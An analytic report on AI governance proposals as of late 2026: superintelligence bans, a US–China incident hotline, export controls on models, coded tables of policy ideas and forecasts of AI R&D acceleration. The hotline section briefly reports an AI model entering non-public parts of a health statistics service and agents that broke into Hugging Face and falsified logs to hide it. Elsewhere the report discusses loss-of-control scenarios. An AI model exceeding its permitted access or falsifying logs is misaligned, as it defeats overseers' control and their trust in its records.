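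Scher and colleagues accept that their treaty would sacrifice useful AI and hurt financial markets. It would also end America's technological lead. They would soften the loss by keeping existing models in use and allowing exemptions for work such as medical technology and self-driving cars, but nobody could build better general-purpose models. They argue that a 10% chance of human extinction is unacceptable whatever the benefits.

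The length of the ban also matters. If a ban lowered the chance of extinction by one percentage point, it would save an expected 80 million lives out of eight billion. If it also delayed medical advances that would save five million lives a year, the loss would equal the gain after 16 years. With a reduction of five percentage points, that would take 80 years. These figures are illustrative and count only people alive now, but they show why someone who thinks the danger is small can reasonably reject a halt lasting decades and still accept a short pause.

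A ban would also restrict freedom, because governments would track researchers and supervise computing. Scher and colleagues answer that without a ban, between one and ten people might end up controlling a superintelligence. This answer is good only if somebody is likely to build one soon.

### Signatures, bills and declarations

The 2023 letter did not produce an official pause. In September 2025, more than 200 people, including ten Nobel laureates, called for international "red lines" for AI by the end of 2026, according to Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for 'red lines' on AI*. At the start of December 2026, four weeks before that deadline, no such agreement was close. The Statement on Superintelligence gathered tens of thousands of signatures, which show that it drew attention but not that it was adopted.

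The idea then reached two legislatures within a month. On 8 September 2026 Alex Sobel, a Labour member of the British parliament, introduced the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, which the campaign group ControlAI had written. The bill would prohibit the development, deployment and operation of superintelligence in Britain and create powers to monitor AI. It would also have the government lead negotiations on an international agreement, according to MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026).

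Bills from individual members, such as Sobel's, rarely become law in Britain because parliament gives them so little time, as Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* points out. *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported that the government declined to support the bill but was considering narrower measures on national security. Sobel had argued that the bill would make ministers confront the danger before Britain chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027. By that standard, the bill may already have had some effect.

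In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill on 3 September and unveiled it on 23 September. It would ban superintelligence permanently and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency writes safety rules. The agency would have cabinet rank, as Barrett (2026) notes in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*. People who broke the ban or the pause could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face what Sanders and Casar call the "corporate death penalty".

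When Sanders announced the bill, Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reported that it was unclear how much support it would get. Like the shutdown bills, it will expire if Congress does not pass it by 3 January.

A weaker text had more powerful backers. On 21 September, leaders of 20 countries and the president of the European Commission published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which Finland's president and Norway's prime minister launched. The leaders asked companies for mandatory testing and independent evaluation before release, and governments for common standards and shared incident reports. They also asked UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crossed certain capability thresholds.

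The statement contains no ban or pause. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) explains that it isn't binding and leaves the thresholds open. The United States and China did not sign, and Lianhe Zaobao's *20多国发联合声明 吁对前沿AI设具约束力安全措施* lists India, Britain, France and Japan among the other countries that didn't. Without the two countries that lead in AI, the signatories could build parts of a verification system but could not stop the race.

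At the UN the next day, President Trump rejected any international scheme for governing AI, according to *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (Aguirre, 2026). He had not changed his mind by November, when he met Xi Jinping in China. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the two agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement from the talks mentions this agreement. Around the same time, Representative Yassamin Ansari called for a pause and a ban before the end of the year. About a hundred people had demonstrated outside OpenAI's office for a US–China treaty, according to HeadTopics' *Manifestations Stop The AI Race*.

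Talks on autonomous weapons that month showed how far a popular proposal can be from a treaty. Nearly 100 countries wanted binding rules quickly, but the forum in Geneva requires every member to agree, and the United States, Russia and Israel objected. The delegates gave themselves two more years to develop proposals, which may be voluntary. A superintelligence treaty could avoid needing such broad agreement by starting with two countries, but both would have to want it.

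### Caution about the ban and neglect of its tools

Advocates of a ban had a draft treaty in 2023, a much fuller one in 2025 and bills in two countries in 2026. Still, no government supports the ban, which counts against the idea that drafting is usually what proposals lack.

Governments and funders had good reasons not to make a ban their priority in 2023. Inspectors could not yet verify compliance, and Amodei's argument that the models of the time were too weak to be worth pausing over had some merit. Scher and colleagues themselves wrote in 2025 that the political will did not exist. The British government has since considered a specific bill and declined to support it, which is closer to setting the idea aside than to overlooking it. Trump's refusal is less informative, because he objects to global regulation of AI in general and has not publicly considered this treaty.

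Preparing for a ban is a separate question from adopting one, because verification takes years to develop and would also help with much weaker agreements. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that it would take two to five years to develop chips that could be monitored remotely, even against a capable state. More than a year after that estimate appeared, they knew of no significant progress. Fortune (2026) reported that employees of several leading AI companies were still asking Washington in July 2026 to support an international effort to build such tools. Researchers had published many designs by then, but governments had not paid to turn them into tested equipment.

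That failure is hard to defend as a matter of priorities. Even a government that opposed any ban would have wanted to know whether a rival was secretly training a dangerous model. Delay also makes secret training harder to detect, because there are more chips to find every year and developers need fewer of them to train such a model. Scher and colleagues propose building up to their treaty in stages, beginning with transparency and confidence-building measures that the United States and China could try without agreeing to a ban.

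## What became of two complete lists of proposals

The five proposals examined so far are well known, so they may have fared better or worse than ordinary ones. A complete list drawn up before the outcomes were known is a fairer sample. Two such lists are short enough to follow in full: the twelve ideas for US policy that Muehlhauser published in April 2023, and eleven policies that advocates catalogued in 2025 because they considered them orphaned.

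Muehlhauser called his twelve ideas tentative personal opinions and said none was original to him. He warned that none had received enough scrutiny and that many could do more harm than good. To his knowledge, none was detailed enough to implement immediately, although experts had begun drafting details for most. He also explained some omissions. For example, he thought AI needed global regulation but had not yet seen a plan for a new agreement or institution that he expected to be both feasible and effective.

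The two lists started from different positions. The advocates picked policies that had stalled, so their list contained no successes in 2025. Muehlhauser picked policies that he thought would reduce risk, and he led grants at a foundation that could pay for work on them. He also asked readers with useful skills, contacts or money to say whether they wanted to develop or promote any of them. His proposals have also had two more years, so they should have done better even if they were not better ideas.

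### Nineteen ideas in December 2026

Four ideas appear on both lists: chip tracking, antitrust permission, developer liability and public money for safety research. Merging them leaves 19. The table gives each idea the highest status it qualifies for at the start of December 2026:

- **Adopted:** a binding rule or a running programme does most of what the list asked for, even if a state created it.
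- **Partly adopted:** a government or company has put a narrower version into effect or formally committed itself to one.
- **In a live bill:** a bill before Congress would do at least part of what the list asked for.
- **Dormant:** none of these applies.

Speeches, unwritten understandings, withdrawn rules and expired bills do not count. Voluntary action by a company counts only if the list was addressed to companies. An asterisk marks a doubtful coding.

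| Idea | List | Status | Event behind the coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | 2023 | Adopted* | California's S.B. 53 requires developers to report serious incidents |
| Testing, including by outsiders | 2023 | Partly adopted | Illinois approved mandatory outside evaluation in 2026 |
| Access to models for outside researchers | 2025 | Partly adopted | Anthropic promised in September 2026 to give outside evaluators permanent access |
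| US–China crisis hotline | 2025 | Partly adopted* | The two governments agreed on an incident channel in September 2026 |
| Export controls on AI models | 2023 | Partly adopted* | The government reportedly applied them to one model in June 2026 |
| Information security requirements | 2023 | Partly adopted* | S.B. 53 makes developers publish how they protect unreleased models |
| Funding for safety research | Both | Partly adopted* | The White House's AI Action Plan of 2025 called for a research programme |
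| Funding for defensive security research | 2023 | Partly adopted* | The Pentagon's research agency ran a contest for AI that repairs software flaws |
| Company promises to follow safety standards | 2025 | Partly adopted* | OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the EU's Code of Practice in 2025 |
| Security features on chips | 2023 | In a live bill | The Senate's defense bill included the Chip Security Act |
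| Chip tracking and licences for large clusters | Both | In a live bill* | The same Act would require location checks on exported chips |
| Antitrust permission | Both | In a live bill | Senators Banks and Schiff proposed an exemption for sharing warnings |
| Developer liability | Both | In a live bill | Senators Durbin and Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in 2025 |
| Rapid shutdown | 2023 | In a live bill | Representatives Lieu and Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act |
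| Licences for frontier models | 2023 | Dormant | President Trump's order of June 2026 ruled out mandatory licensing |
| Windfall clause | 2025 | Dormant | No company is known to have signed one |
| Visas for AI researchers | 2025 | Dormant | President Trump put a $100,000 fee on many new skilled-worker visas in 2025 |
| Mandatory insurance | 2025 | Dormant | No sponsor is known |
| Limits on autonomous weapons | 2025 | Dormant* | Talks in Geneva continue without a binding rule |

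Of Muehlhauser's twelve ideas, one counts as adopted, five as partly adopted, five as live bills and one, licensing, as dormant. Of the advocates' eleven, four count as partly adopted, three as live bills and four as dormant.

The doubtful codings change the totals a good deal:

| Status | Coding in the table | Every doubt resolved against the idea | Every doubt resolved in its favour |
|---|---|---|---|
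| Adopted | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Partly adopted | 8 | 3 | 10 |
| In a live bill | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| Dormant | 5 | 11 | 4 |

Incident reporting would drop to partly adopted if only a federal law counted. Six of the partly adopted ideas could count as dormant on a strict reading. For example, S.B. 53 requires developers to describe their security but sets no strict standard for it, and the advocates wanted companies to follow NIST's American framework, not a European code. Chip tracking could move up to partly adopted if Nvidia's own location checks counted, and so could limits on autonomous weapons if an unwritten understanding between Trump and Xi counted.

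However the 19 ideas are coded, at most one has been adopted in full, and at least eight have got as far as a pending bill. The bills expire on 3 January 2027 unless Congress passes them by then, and two of the five entries depend on the same bill. If Congress passes none of them, ten ideas will be dormant under the table's coding until someone reintroduces the bills.

Broad wording also makes the results look better than they are. Muehlhauser asked for "certain kinds" of incident reporting, which almost any reporting law would satisfy. One of his suggestions for emergency shutdowns was a switch that cuts a data centre's power and is not connected to any network, so that hackers cannot reach it. He noted that a fire at a Strasbourg data centre was worse because there was no off switch. The AI Kill Switch Act is a looser version of his suggestion because it relies on controls that the company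 operates.

### The US–China crisis hotline

In 2024 an article from Lawfare and the Brookings Institution called for an AI incidents hotline like the one between Washington and Moscow during the Cold War. If an AI system did damage across a border, the government of the country it came from could quickly explain that it had not ordered an attack. The advocates who put the hotline on their list a year later knew of no detailed plan for one. They wanted a plan to settle:

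- who would staff the line, and with what authority;
- which incidents would justify a call;
- what the operators would do after a serious report, and who would handle lesser ones;
- how they would recognise a faked voice or an AI system misusing the line;
- how to protect the line from jamming and cyberattack;
- what the United States could do if China did not answer.

China has declined such calls before. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister refused to speak to his American counterpart.

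In September 2026 the two governments agreed to set up a channel without publicly answering these questions. They had held a first dialogue on AI that month during trade talks in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). Trump and Xi then met in Washington, and on 25 September the White House announced a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents and a continuing dialogue, with the next exchange due by November (Khaleej Times, *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*, 2026). *Urgent* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, reported the same two results.

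In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the channel would let either government quickly notify the other of a serious incident involving its models. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out that public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel, what counted as an incident or what should happen after an alert. These are half of the questions the advocates had listed in 2025.

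Specialists expect different thresholds for an alert. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo suggests that an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country could trigger one. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

In June 2026, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian health statistics service during an internal exercise. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI found no evidence of access to records tied to individual patients. If the service had been Chinese, Triolo's threshold would have required Washington to call Beijing, but Chan's probably would not have.

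Triolo also thinks each government first needs a domestic rule that makes its major AI companies report serious incidents, since Washington cannot warn Beijing about an accident it has not heard of. California's law gives developers 15 days to report in most cases, so a company could obey it and still report much too late for a crisis call. The company may also be mistaken about what happened, because an agent can tamper with the evidence. VOA notes that the agents that broke into Hugging Face tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs.

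The Chinese side also seems to regard the design as unfinished. Wallstreetcn's *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from an account linked to Chinese state television, predicted that the November talks would cover how to grade risks and what each side must report. It also called for reporting deadlines and consequences for failing to report.

It is unclear whether those talks took place. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* said Trump and Xi were due to discuss the hotline in Shenzhen on 18 and 19 November. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* gave the 27th as the date of the next formal dialogue, and on 24 November Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described it as due that month, but neither report confirms that the two sides met.

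The hotline's history is partly evidence against the advocates' explanation of why proposals stall, because two governments committed to it without a published design. But it also supports their complaint, because the missing design is now the main obstacle to a working line, and researchers could have prepared much of it in 2024 for little money. An earlier draft still might not have produced a stronger agreement. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that September's limited results may be close to the most that relations between the two countries allow.

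The return of the hotline idea is weak evidence that anyone had neglected it, because the incidents of 2026 gave both governments a reason they had lacked two years earlier to want one.

### Export controls on AI models

Muehlhauser's first idea was to control the export of frontier AI models to any country. A trained model is a file that anyone who has it can copy, so a single transfer can spread it permanently. He suggested defining the controlled models by a threshold, such as the compute that $1 billion could buy in 2023. If a chip cost $2 an hour to use and performed 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, that would have been about 7 × 10²⁶ operations.

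He also wanted to limit online access to models. A user who never receives the model file can still use a large model's answers to train a smaller model that performs about as well.

In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued a rule of this kind as part of a framework for AI exports. It required a licence to export the weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but exempted models whose weights the developer had published. The exemption addressed an objection that the economist Tyler Cowen had raised in 2023. In Marginal Revolution's *Ideas for regulating AI safety*, he asked whether Muehlhauser wanted to ban all open-source AI and feared that such rules would drive work underground.

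The Trump administration announced the framework's withdrawal in May 2025, two days before companies had to comply with most of it. The Commerce Department complained that the framework was bureaucratic and sorted friendly countries into tiers. Those complaints were mostly about chips, so the withdrawal was not a considered rejection of controls on models. The withdrawal also left no results by which to judge the framework.

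Export controls on models had a practical test in June 2026, when the government reportedly used them on Anthropic's model Fable 5, and the company disabled it. This suggests that the government can enforce such a control against a company that keeps a model on its own servers, because the company can cut off access. The control can also affect more people than Muehlhauser intended. He wanted to limit the spread of dangerous models, but disabling a model also takes it away from lawful users.

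A published rule with a threshold would be fairer than a decision about one model, because a developer would know before release whether it needed a licence. Officials would also find it harder to use the controls to favour or punish a particular company.

The episode does not establish that export controls make anyone safer, because nobody can observe the misuse that might have happened otherwise. Controls also have two limits that a single trial would not reveal. Licensing does not stop theft, so protection against it depends on the security requirements elsewhere on Muehlhauser's list. American controls do not cover models that Chinese companies develop. If the best Chinese models are six months behind, a perfect American control will keep a given ability from foreign users for about six months. That delay could matter a great deal for a model that finds software vulnerabilities, because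 defenders could use the time to repair them, but it would matter much less for most other abilities.

The Commerce Department still works mainly on hardware. Lau and colleagues report that on 16 November 2026 it issued an interim rule to close a loophole that had let Chinese developers rent restricted chips through data centres abroad. For models, the obvious next step would be a narrow rule on closed weights, separate from the disputes over chips that ended the 2025 framework.

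### Incident reporting, research money and liability

Incident reporting has gone further than any other idea on the two lists. Muehlhauser compared it with reporting duties in aviation and rules on data breaches, and suggested that a regulator keep many reports confidential. Legislators therefore had working examples to copy, and a reporting duty does not require anyone to decide in advance which AI systems are safe. There is still no federal reporting duty. According to Lau and colleagues, Representative Trahan's rewrite of the FRONTIER Act would expand incident reporting, and a group of business leaders has asked for mandatory reports.

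Public money for safety research has come in small amounts. The advocates put federal spending on AI research at half a billion dollars a year, and the $20 million allocated to safety in 2023 is 4% of that. The AI Action Plan of 2025 called for research on interpretability (how a model arrives at its outputs) and on ways to control AI systems, but did not specify an amount. Muehlhauser warned that loosely defined grants can speed up AI capabilities more than safety, so a useful proposal would have to say which research to fund and how much money the researchers could use. In 2025 the advocates were still asking somebody to work this out.

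The two lists differ on liability. Muehlhauser wanted the law to make clear when developers must pay for harm, including harm from careless security. The advocates wanted strict liability, under which a developer pays even if it took reasonable care. The AI LEAD Act would let people sue over defective AI products. Cowen opposes making the supplier of a general-purpose technology liable. His objection has some force where a user deliberately misuses a model, but much less where the developer let it be stolen. The advocates also wanted laws in all 50 states and test cases in the courts. Judges can change liability law without a legislature, so this idea depends less than most on a sponsor in Congress.

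### Visas, insurance and autonomous weapons

Supporters of easier visas argue that foreign researchers would widen America's lead over China, which would make it less risky for American companies to slow down for safety. But a larger lead helps only if companies use it to slow down, and the visas might also admit spies. Muehlhauser considered skilled immigration in 2023 but left it off his list because he was unsure whether moving researchers to the United States would speed up AI. The present administration's immigration policy is another obstacle.

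The questions that advocates of mandatory insurance raised about the amount and scope of cover are still open. American law handles the risk of huge claims from nuclear accidents by requiring plants to carry private insurance for smaller accidents and making all plant operators share the cost of larger ones, up to a cap. Nobody seems to have worked out a similar scheme for AI in enough detail to put in a bill.

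Autonomous weapons have long been hard to define, which complicates proposals to limit them. The AI researcher Stuart Russell suggested banning those that weigh less than 400 grams, to prevent swarms of small drones that hunt people while still allowing weapons that destroy tanks. Advocates of this ban traced the 400-gram figure to an 1868 declaration on exploding bullets, and the figure might not suit modern drones.

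The understanding between Trump and Xi in November 2026 is even less precise. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Bessent says both sides agreed that "no major military operation" should begin without a person involved. A drone strike on one soldier might not count as a major operation, even if the drone chose the target, and one person could approve an attack in which machines then select thousands of targets. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that commanders under pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations unless there are clear limits on which decisions humans must make.

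### Do the dormant ideas share a defect?

Each of the five dormant ideas has a different known problem. Licensing lacks reliable tests, a windfall clause is hard to enforce, easier visas might do harm, insurers cannot easily price an AI catastrophe, and major military powers object to a weapons treaty. But unsolved problems do not distinguish these ideas from the others, because the hotline found two powerful sponsors while nearly all the questions about it were unanswered.

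A clearer difference is that the proposals that made progress often had sponsors with another reason to want them. Members of Congress took up chip tracking to stop smuggling. AI companies want antitrust permission partly because it would protect them from lawsuits. Washington and Beijing both benefit if neither mistakes an accident for an attack. By contrast, the politicians who want to share AI wealth mostly prefer public shareholdings to a windfall clause. Sam Altman, once the best-known supporter of licensing, now opposes government approval before release. This explanation is plausible but easy to fit in hindsight, because almost any sponsor turns out to have some other motive.

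The critic who quickly sorted the orphaned policies in 2025 provides a better test, because those ratings came before most of the outcomes. The critic considered four ideas robustly good. Three of them, the hotline, compute monitoring and antitrust permission, have moved. The fourth, the windfall clause, is dormant, but the critic had also rated it as less pressing. The critic could not tell whether visas, insurance and action against autonomous weapons would do more good than harm, and all three are dormant. Four of the eleven ideas on that list are dormant altogether. If the critic's doubts had nothing to do with the outcomes, the chance that three ideas picked at random would all be dormant is

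(4 × 3 × 2) / (11 × 10 × 9) ≈ 2.4%

The result is fragile. If the understanding between Trump and Xi counts as partial adoption, only three ideas on the whole list are dormant, and two of those are among the three doubtful ones. Chance alone would produce a match at least that close about 15% of the time. The critic may also have judged ideas more favourably when they seemed politically realistic. Still, the pattern is roughly what one would expect if potential sponsors shared the critic's doubts about whether these policies would help, which gives some support to the view that the field was filtering its proposals.

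Among the dormant ideas, that defence is weakest for mandatory insurance. The critic worried that insured companies would become careless, but insurers have long limited this effect with deductibles, the part of a loss that the customer pays, and they can refuse to cover a company with poor safety practices. An actuary could probably work out within a few months whether any insurer would sell the cover and at what price, but in 2025 the advocates were still suggesting that someone send an actuary a sample policy.

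## How far the proposals depend on fast AI progress

Insurance, visas and the other dormant ideas each have a particular problem, but sceptics also argue that most AI governance proposals make sense only if AI advances very quickly. When Muehlhauser published his twelve ideas in 2023, Tyler Cowen objected that they were "based on fears that have never even been modeled". Another commenter thought any regulation was premature because nobody was training anything close to general intelligence.

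Muehlhauser gave some grounds for the charge by writing that he considered existential risk from AI a plausible and urgent concern. But a proposal can be sound without everything its author believes being true. Someone might want incident reporting because they fear superintelligence, and the reports would still be useful if AI only ever caused ordinary accidents.

### Sorting proposals by what they assume

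Narayanan, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *AI Governance at the Frontier*, a report from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, looked for the conditions that have to be true for a proposal to work. They examined five American proposals: OpenAI's 2023 account of its own safety policies, a framework from three civil society groups, the 2023 paper by 24 researchers that suggested licensing, S.B. 1047, and the outline that became Senator Romney's bill. Their method has three steps:

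1. Break each proposal into its goal, the things it would govern, the people who would act and the tools they would use.
2. Compare the parts. Can these people use these tools, and would the tools achieve the goal?
3. Write down each condition this reveals, and mark which proposals rely on it.

S.B. 1047, for example, required developers to hire outside auditors, so it assumed that competent auditors existed and would get enough access.

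All five proposals assume that risk-management standards, information sharing and disclosures by companies are necessary or useful. Four assume that the government has enough technical talent, that outside auditors can do the work, and that developers can turn general guidance into practice. The proposals share fewer assumptions about techniques. Two or three rely on preventing the theft of models, for instance, or on monitoring who uses large amounts of compute. Only S.B. 1047 assumes that a developer can shut a model down completely.

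None of these assumptions concerns the speed of AI progress. This is only weak evidence against the sceptics' charge, because Narayanan and colleagues left out the question of *when* to govern. They did so because the proposals rarely discussed which measures should come first. An assumption about speed can also be implicit in another assumption. Most of the five proposals assume that frontier AI could cause a catastrophe, and someone who expects such AI in 2080 could accept this and still see no reason to act now. The five are also well-known proposals with concrete recommendations, and they include neither a windfall clause nor a ban.

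### Timelines and takeoff

"Fast progress" can mean a short timeline or a fast takeoff. A *timeline* is the time until AI reaches some milestone, such as doing a researcher's job. *Takeoff* is what happens after that, and a fast takeoff is a rise from roughly human-level to far superhuman AI within months or a few years. *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, makes a claim about each. It says that AI agents may match human researchers on months-long projects in under a decade (timeline), and that some economic models predict many years of progress would then fit into months (takeoff).

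AI could match human researchers soon without improving quickly afterwards, and it could improve quickly even if it matches them much later. For example, it could match them in 2028 and then improve slowly for twenty years because experiments take time and chips are scarce. It could also reach that level only in 2060 and become far superhuman by 2061.

Two further premises often accompany fast progress. One is that a few firms will control the best AI. The other is loss of control, meaning that an AI system acts against its developers' wishes and they can't stop it. The five main proposals need these four premises to very different degrees:

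| Proposal | Short timelines | Fast takeoff | Concentration in a few firms | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windfall clause | Not needed | Not needed, but makes extreme profits more likely | Essential | Must not happen, or nobody can collect |
| Antitrust permission for a joint slowdown | Needed, or Congress has time to regulate instead | Strengthens the case | Needed, so that a few companies can slow the frontier | One of several dangers that would justify it |
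| Chip tracking | Not needed | Not needed | Needed among chipmakers | Not needed |
| Licensing | Not needed, but makes it urgent | Strengthens the case | Makes it easier to run | Misuse is enough |
| Ban on superintelligence | Needed for a ban now | Strengthens the case | Makes it easier to enforce | Needed, unless the fear is that someone will seize power |

For two proposals, the dependence on fast AI progress looks quite different when their parts are considered separately. The case for letting companies exchange warnings depends on none of the four premises, because companies already face attacks that their competitors would want to hear about. The power to halt a running model works better if takeoff is slow, because officials may not react in time to a system that becomes far more capable in a few days.

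The case for chip tracking depends on dangerous AI continuing to need many chips. A fast takeoff could make the register less useful if AI systems found much more efficient ways to train their successors. Locating smuggled chips would still help enforce export controls.

Proposals for a ban or a long delay depend most on the disputed premises. The AI Futures Project argues for a managed delay by claiming that companies will probably build smarter-than-human AI within one to ten years, that no company will have much of a lead or slow down alone, and that humans will lose control if the race continues. It adds that if the companies do keep control, a tiny group of people will hold unprecedented power. Either outcome would support a delay, so showing that humans would keep control wouldn't refute the plan, though refuting the timeline would remove most of its urgency.

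### How likely does fast progress have to be?

Suppose fast progress has a probability *p* of happening while a proposal would be in force. The proposal is worth pursuing if

*p* × (benefit under fast progress) + (1 − *p*) × (benefit under slow progress) > cost

If the benefit is larger under fast progress, this can be solved for the lowest *p* that justifies the proposal:

threshold = (cost − benefit under slow progress) / (benefit under fast progress − benefit under slow progress)

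The numbers below are illustrative and have no particular unit.

| Kind of proposal | Benefit under fast progress | Benefit under slow progress | Cost | Threshold for *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Useful only under fast progress | 100 | 0 | 10 | 10% |
| Useful either way | 60 | 20 | 10 | None |
| Harmful under slow progress | 100 | −20 | 10 | 25% |

Incident reporting would probably be worth adopting even if fast AI progress were impossible. The case for a ban depends more on fast progress, because under slow progress a ban would mainly deprive people of useful AI.

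Preparation has a much lower threshold because it costs less and commits nobody to the full proposal. Suppose a draft treaty or a tested inspection method costs 0.5. Governments will adopt the ban only if they see fast progress coming, and the preparation raises the chance that they manage it in time by 20 percentage points. Adoption under fast progress is worth 100 − 10 = 90, so preparing is worthwhile if

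*p* × 0.20 × 90 > 0.5, or *p* > 2.8%

The threshold for preparing the ban is therefore about a ninth of the threshold for adopting it, mostly because a government that waits for evidence avoids the harm a ban would do if progress is slow.

Two things could raise the threshold for preparation again. First, a fast takeoff might give so little warning that a finished draft raised the chance of timely adoption by only 5 points, which would put the threshold at 11%. Second, having a draft might lead governments to adopt the ban by mistake, which was part of Olvera's reason for restricting her database. If the draft adds 2 points to the chance of adoption under slow progress, where adoption loses 30 (the cost plus the harm), the threshold rises from the original 2.8% to 5.9%.

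### The case for a low probability

The best-known argument that *p* is low is *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. (Mina Narayanan, who led the study of assumptions, is a different researcher.) They expect AI to change the economy over decades, as electricity did, because companies must first turn new methods into products, and people and institutions then learn to use them slowly. A hospital, for example, has to test a diagnostic tool and change its procedures before it can rely on the tool. Narayanan and Kapoor favour policies that make society more resilient whatever happens, and they warn that restricting powerful AI to a few trusted firms would create new dangers.

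The AI Futures Project replied in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that people were already adopting AI unusually quickly. The comparison with electricity is also incomplete, because a takeoff could begin inside the AI companies, which can use new models for their own research without waiting for hospitals to adopt them. Whether AI is speeding up that research is therefore better evidence about takeoff than how many businesses have adopted AI.

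Ramez Naam, a technology writer, thinks even that evidence points to slow progress. Forecasters often rely on METR's *time horizon*, which is how long a person would need to do the tasks that a model completes at a given success rate. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares such estimates with records of real work inside two companies. After adjusting for unclear instructions and faulty tools, he put the horizon at an 80% success rate at about nine minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI. Estimates extrapolated from benchmarks were 33 times as long as his figure for OpenAI.

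A 33-fold gap is about five doublings. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), Daniel Kokotajlo estimated a four-month doubling time for the horizon on METR's benchmark. If the real horizon grew at that rate, it would close the gap in 20 months, so the gap alone would delay the fast forecasts by less than two years. Naam's more important finding is that OpenAI's real horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than in those forecasts, though this is based on only a few months of data from one company.

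### Measurements from inside the companies

The best evidence for a higher *p* comes from METR's 11-week investigation at Anthropic. METR concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks, though METR would not have been surprised by a multiple near 1.3 or 3. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, quotes the findings at length and reports that Anthropic's scores on its own version of a standard capabilities index had been rising 1.9 times as fast, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

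METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Since 2^0.8 is about 1.7, AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast.

That is much less than Anthropic's employees reported about themselves. In The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, users of its best internal model put their productivity at about 12 times what it would be without AI. Both figures could be right. If AI made half the work of research 12 times faster and left the other half unchanged, such as waiting for experiments to finish, the whole would go

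1 / (0.5 + 0.5/12) ≈ 1.8 times as fast

The estimate has serious weaknesses. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) acknowledges that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check that evidence. When METR included models from all developers, the acceleration fell to 1.4 times, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Naam argues that much of Anthropic's gain came from catching up with its rivals. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who attribute much of the acceleration to faster growth in spending and other inputs. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but this doesn't rule out other spending as a cause.

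OpenAI's figures are less dramatic. In September, *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had built an automated "research intern" and was making good progress towards an automated researcher by March 2028. It also warned that overall progress would probably lag behind its measures of coding and experiments, because research has many bottlenecks. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian account of a second report in November, says that agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Researchers still credited people with most of the key ideas behind the company's latest models.

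OpenAI's models had improved by 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on its version of the capabilities index. Epoch AI estimated 14 points a year for the whole frontier since late 2024. OpenAI's rate is about 17% faster, though the two figures cover different models and periods. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) points out that OpenAI published richer data than METR could, and that this supported people who take AI's risks seriously but doubt a runaway takeoff.

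A doubled pace fits two years of progress into one, but a fast takeoff requires progress to keep accelerating as better AI produces still better AI. METR saw no significant bottleneck that would prevent this within 12 months, but its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the investigation. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes METR's finding that AI could not yet make major contributions to the most important parts of training without human help.

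### How much the forecasts move

The AI Futures Project changed its forecasts sharply after METR's report. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their timelines had become only slightly shorter. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. They mean AI so good that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than do without it. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

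Eli Lifland's median for the superhuman researcher had been about 2030. It moved by three years in three months, mainly because of one heavily redacted report. Before the report, the chance of so much acceleration by November was below 4% in even the group's most aggressive model. Lifland and colleagues published their new post quickly and admit that it may contain modelling errors. Their figures are a reason to take fast progress seriously, but they are not a stable estimate of *p*.

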